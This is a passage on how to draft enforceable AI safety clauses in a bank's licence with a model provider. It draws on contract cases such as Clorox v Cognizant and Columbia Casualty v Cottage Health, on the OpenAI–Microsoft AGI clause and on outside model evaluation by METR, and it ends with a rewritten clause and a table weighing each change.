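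Some reasons for vagueness are more self-interested. Thomas (2023), in *Decision Tree for Choosing Between Vague and Precise Contract Language*, advises drafters to stay vague if that gives them a material strategic advantage, or if a precise term would reveal confidential information, send a bad signal, contain serious errors or let the other side get round it. A developer could use nearly all of these reasons to refuse a specific safeguard. A specific promise would be easier to sue on, might help attackers and could be out of date within months.

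Choi and Triantis (2010), in *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design*, defend deliberate vagueness in company takeovers, where a buyer can often withdraw after a "material adverse change" that the contract barely defines. One benefit is that the expense of litigating such a term discourages weak claims. But it may also discourage the bank, whose claim may look weak only because the Provider holds the evidence.

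Some parties do not expect to use a court. Robert Scott has argued that businesses sometimes leave a deal indefinite and rely on reputation and reciprocity, each treating the other well to get the same in return. Tightening such a deal could do harm. Scott and Stephan, in *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, cite some evidence that the threat of sanctions can crowd out voluntary performance. A Provider facing a long schedule of penalties might do only what the schedule requires. However, the bank can reward only the good behaviour it sees, and customers cannot see most safety work.

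### An outside yardstick and a fixed floor

The simplest way to improve a vague clause is to say what performance will be compared with. In *Bloor v Falstaff*, the case about the neglected beer brands, the trial judge compared Falstaff's sales with those of Rheingold and Schaefer, two brewers of roughly similar size that also distributed their own beer. The contract had not mentioned either brewer. Franchise companies often avoid arguments over which comparison to use by requiring each outlet to keep its sales in line with those of similar outlets.

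A benchmark named in a contract can fail. In *Eastern Air Lines v Gulf Oil* (1975), the parties tied the price of jet fuel to a published price for one type of crude oil, which stopped following the market when the US government regulated prices during the oil crisis. The court refused to choose a replacement. Scott and Triantis suggest adding a fallback, such as "any other appropriate index". That would not help if the benchmark were other developers' safeguards and those developers all reduced them together, so a clause that relies on an outside benchmark also needs a minimum standard.

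Taco Bell's 1996 franchise agreement combines an open standard with fixed duties. The franchisee must use its "best efforts" to run the restaurant, and it must also attend training, keep the hours in the company manual and sell only authorised products. If it neglects one of the fixed duties, a court can find a breach without deciding whether it used its best efforts.

Listing minimum duties can accidentally narrow a general standard, because judges tend to read a general phrase as covering only things like the ones listed beside it. In one Missouri case, a lease let the landlord end the tenancy for "good cause" and then gave examples, including unpaid rent and serious damage. The court held that keeping a dog, which the lease prohibited, was not good cause. If the bank listed logging and identity checks as examples of safeguards, the Provider could argue that the clause didn't cover training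 the Model to refuse fraudsters, because that is a different kind of safeguard. Taco Bell's lawyers avoided the problem by writing that the specific duties applied "without limiting the generality of the foregoing".

Contracts with two measures should also say which one prevails. The Robin Rigg contractor had to pay partly because its contract made the industry standard a minimum. Anthropic's promise to protect confidential information as it protects its own, and with at least reasonable care, is in effect a "stricter of" clause. Such a clause constrains behaviour only as much as its firmest part does, and if every part is vague, a judge has to interpret each one before deciding which is strictest.

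### Passwords at Clorox

Clorox's lawsuit against Cognizant, which ran its IT service desk, shows the value of specific procedures. According to Today's General Counsel's *Clorox Sues Cognizant After Hack Exposes Lapses in Identity Verification* (2025), service desk staff had to verify callers' identities through Clorox's MyID system and notify the relevant people after any reset. Clorox alleges that in August 2023 a hacker phoned, asked for passwords and got them without any identity check. In a transcript quoted in Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025), the caller said he had no password, and the agent replied, "So let me provide the password to you OK?"

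If Clorox proves that the procedure applied and the transcripts are genuine, it will hardly need an expert to explain what reasonable security is. Cognizant has said publicly that Clorox hired it for "a narrow scope of help desk services which Cognizant reasonably performed". This shifts the dispute from whether the agent checked the caller's identity to what Cognizant had agreed to do and whether it did so reasonably. A contract that sets out a precise procedure therefore needs to state just as clearly who must follow it.

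Clorox had also asked about training. One of its managers requested an updated procedure in February 2023, and Cognizant's service desk lead eventually marked the item complete and commented "Educated the team", according to the complaint as reposted by CISO2CISO. Clorox calls this a lie. Such a brief confirmation is useful evidence after an attack, but it did not prevent this one. A list of the staff trained, or a few test calls by Clorox, might have revealed the problem six months earlier.

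Clorox sued Cognizant for breach of contract, breach of the implied covenant of good faith, gross negligence and intentional misrepresentation (TechRadar, *Clorox sues Cognizant for "giving away" passwords which led to major breach*). In March 2026 a California judge dismissed the misrepresentation claim but let most of the $380 million case continue (Atkins, 2026, *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*). At that point, no court had decided whether the allegations were true.

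### An insurer's conditions

Insurers are in a stronger position than most customers because they can refuse to pay. Columbia Casualty sold the hospital operator Cottage Health a $10 million data breach policy. In a "Risk Control Self Assessment" that formed part of its application, Cottage answered yes when asked, for example, whether it checked for security patches at least weekly and replaced factory default settings. The policy excluded any loss involving a failure to "continuously implement the procedures and risk controls" in the application, which turned Cottage's answers into continuing duties.

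Late in 2013, the records of about 32,500 patients became accessible on the internet. Columbia Casualty paid $4.125 million to settle the patients' class action, plus more than $1 million for lawyers and the response to the breach, then sued to recover all of it. Its *Complaint for Declaratory Judgment, Rescission and Reimbursement of Defense and Settlement Payments* (2016) alleges that a default setting had allowed anonymous access since the server's operating system was installed, and that some software was too old for patches to exist.

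The conditions were clear enough to test, but they did not prevent the breach. If Columbia is right, Cottage gave false answers and nobody checked them until there was a claim. Insurance Thought Leadership's *The Devil Is in the Details of Cyber* points out that Columbia did not allege wilful or even reckless conduct. Companies buy this insurance largely to cover their own carelessness, so an exclusion this broad could leave them with little cover. Columbia's policy did have exceptions, for instance where an employee negligently got round an existing control.

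As of the last reports of the case, the courts had not decided whether the exclusion was valid. A federal judge dismissed Columbia's first suit in July 2015 because the policy required the parties to try mediation or arbitration first, and the ruling did not address the exclusion (Business Insurance, 2015). Mediation failed and Columbia sued again. The court paused that suit because of a parallel state case, and Columbia was appealing the pause in May 2017, according to *Data Breach Coverage Case Wrongly Paused, 9th Circ. Told* (Sistrunk, 2017).

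Two of Columbia's methods would suit a customer. Its policy let Cottage replace a listed control with one "at least as effective", so the list did not lock in old technology. Columbia also reserved its rights in writing each time it paid, so that Cottage could not treat the payments as an admission that the policy covered the loss. A no-waiver clause is meant to preserve rights automatically, but it does not settle arguments about what the contract means. The bank should therefore add that its silence is not evidence of what the safety clause requires, and still respond in writing when it receives a test report it dislikes.

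### Records, assessors and the burden of proof

Audit rights make a promise easier to enforce because they give the customer evidence before anything has gone wrong. Taco Bell can inspect a franchisee's restaurant and books, and if the reported sales are wrong, the franchisee pays for the inspection. Audit rights only help customers who use them. Cottage told its insurer, Columbia, that it audited its outside vendors every year. Columbia alleges that Cottage failed or refused to supply evidence of audits of the vendor involved in the breach when asked for it.

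A bank would struggle to audit an AI model on its own, but METR already examines leading developers' models with their cooperation. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works). Each also shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR then wrote a private report for each developer, and the developers approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

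Developers also redact their safety reports before publishing them, a problem METR has partly addressed. When it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its Opus 4.6 model, METR (2026) read the unredacted version and assessed whether the redactions were justified. METR accepts no payment for this work, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although companies give it access and free use of their models.

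METR has no obligation to the bank, and its reports concentrate on severe risks, so they may not mention a flaw that lets fraudsters extract account details. Outside testing also depends on the developer's consent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the two companies nearly agreed to test each other's models but abandoned the deal after it had reached the contracts stage.

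The bank can also protect itself by shifting the burden of proof. Scott and Triantis found many commercial contracts that assign this burden, including a technology licence under which a party claiming an exception to the confidentiality rules had to prove it. They found no direct authority on whether courts must follow such clauses, but they expect courts to enforce reasonable ones. The contract could require the Provider to prove that its safeguards were adequate if it has not kept its test records. This would not burden a Provider that kept them, and it would have helped a party like Shell, which twice failed to obtain documents from the other side.

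### An expert panel that could disappear

Parties can also send a vague question to an expert instead of a judge. If the contract makes the expert's decision final, English courts will generally not reopen it unless the expert acted dishonestly or departed from the instructions. A well-known recent example in AI concerned when OpenAI would reach artificial general intelligence (AGI).

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause to 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI and obtained rights only to its "pre-AGI" technology. A lot of money therefore depended on the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A later agreement reportedly tied AGI instead to the ability to earn about $100 billion in profits for early investors, which is easier to measure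 but has little to do with intelligence.

In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. According to OpenAI (2025), Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue until AGI. Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. A joint statement in February 2026 confirmed that the definition of AGI and the process for verifying it had not changed.

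The arrangement lasted six months. In April, OpenAI (2026) announced an amendment under which the payments run until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", subject to a cap, and Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive. The announcement does not mention the panel, and Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead. In September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed that the company had reached AGI, according to Insider Monkey's *OpenAI Declares “AGI Era” With Astra Launch*. Under the old terms, a formal declaration would have gone to the panel, with billions of dollars at stake.

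The panel is a weak model for a safety clause, partly because it would have acted only after OpenAI made a declaration. An expert who can rule on safeguards only when the Provider asks is a weak check, so either side should be able to refer a dispute to the expert. The two companies could also remove the panel whenever they both preferred certainty. No wording in an ordinary contract can prevent that, and outsiders who had relied on the expert would probably have no say.

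### Suspension and agreed damages

Lenders often have the right to demand early repayment if they believe in good faith that the borrower may not pay. Loan agreements pair this broad power with specific defaults, such as failing to insure an asset, partly to stop lenders using the power as an excuse to lend the money elsewhere at a higher rate. The bank could ask for a similar right to switch off an unsafe feature and stop paying for it. If it stopped paying without an express right, it could face a claim for unpaid fees, as Silverpop's customer did. But a bank that relies on the Model to answer thousands of customers a day may never dare to use the right.

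Agreed damages avoid that problem because the bank can collect them without losing the service. The most useful kind are payable for omitting the precaution, not for the fraud. Suppose the Provider owes $50,000 under the licence for every month it runs the Model without the filter, which costs $200,000 a year. Omitting the filter for a year would cost it $600,000 in damages. If the bank has an even chance of finding out, the expected cost is $300,000, so the filter is cheaper. Below a one-in-three chance, the Provider saves money by leaving the filter out, so agreed damages need to be paired with audit rights.

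American courts will not enforce a sum payable on breach if it is unreasonably large compared with the expected or actual loss, and English courts will not enforce one that is out of all proportion to the customer's legitimate interest. The drafter should exempt the sum from the liability cap.

### Model clauses

Drafters can start from published model clauses. The EU's model clauses for public bodies that buy AI, updated in March 2025, follow the AI Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. They come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The Society for Computers and Law, a British association for technology lawyers, published sample clauses in 2023 that companies can select and adapt.

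The EU clauses suit a buyer that can insist on its own terms, and a supplier of high-risk systems will owe many of the same duties under the Act anyway. The British clauses are a starting point for negotiation. Neither set can settle how safe a particular model must be. The EU clauses repeat the Act's open terms, including an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and leave the parties to fill in the details in annexes. A bank that signed them with blank annexes would be little better off than under the specimen clause.

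### The specimen clause, rewritten

The original clause promised "reasonable and appropriate safeguards, consistent with industry standards, against misuse of the Model". A tighter version might read:

An open safety clause can constrain behaviour if the contract also sets minimum controls, record-keeping duties and remedies. For example, a licence could require the provider to maintain safeguards against misuse that meet the stricter of two standards, that of a careful developer of comparable models and a schedule of minimum controls, and state that the schedule does not limit the first standard. It could define misuse as any use that the provider's usage policy prohibited on the date of the licence, and any attempt to obtain account information without authority. The provider could replace a minimum control only with one at least as effective, after telling the customer. It would have to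 keep its test and monitoring records for three years and show them to the customer's auditor on request. If it did not, it would have to prove that it had maintained the required safeguards. Either party could refer a dispute about compliance to an expert, whose decision would be final, and until then the customer could suspend the affected feature and the fees for it. The provider would pay $50,000 for each month in which a minimum control was not operating, and the limits on liability would not apply to this payment. The customer's silence or acceptance of a release would be neither a waiver nor evidence of what the clause requires.

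| Change | What it adds | What it costs | Why a developer might refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful developer as yardstick (1a) | Common practice is evidence, not a complete defence | Expert witnesses if there is a trial | It could be liable for doing what its rivals do |
| Minimum Controls (1b, 3) | Breaches that need no argument about reasonableness | Engineers' time now, and updates later | The list may age badly or help attackers |
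| Definition of misuse (2) | A fixed target for the safeguards | Little, but new kinds of misuse may fall outside it | It writes the policy for its own protection, not the customer's |
| Records and burden of proof (4) | Evidence before and after a loss | Storage, auditors and confidentiality terms | Records could reach rivals or other claimants |
| Expert and suspension (5) | A quick answer, and a pause while waiting | The expert's fee and the loss of the feature | One customer could interrupt its revenue over a false alarm |
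| Monthly payment (6) | A reason to act before any fraud | Probably a higher price | It pays even if nobody was harmed |
| Silence clause (7) | Protection for a customer that accepted poor tests | Almost nothing | It loses the benefit of the customer's acquiescence |

A developer with thousands of customers has a further reason to refuse most of these changes, because it cannot easily run different safeguards for each, and a concession to one bank will soon spread to other customers. It is more likely to commit to controls it already operates, since doing so would require no change today, though it would stop the developer from quietly dropping them later.

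If the bank could get only some of these terms, it should ask first for the Minimum Controls, the records and the monthly payment. Together they let it discover a missing safeguard and charge for it without having to persuade a judge what was reasonable. For a danger that neither side had thought to list, the bank would still have to rely on paragraph 1(a), which would require expert witnesses and, under most licences, be subject to the cap.
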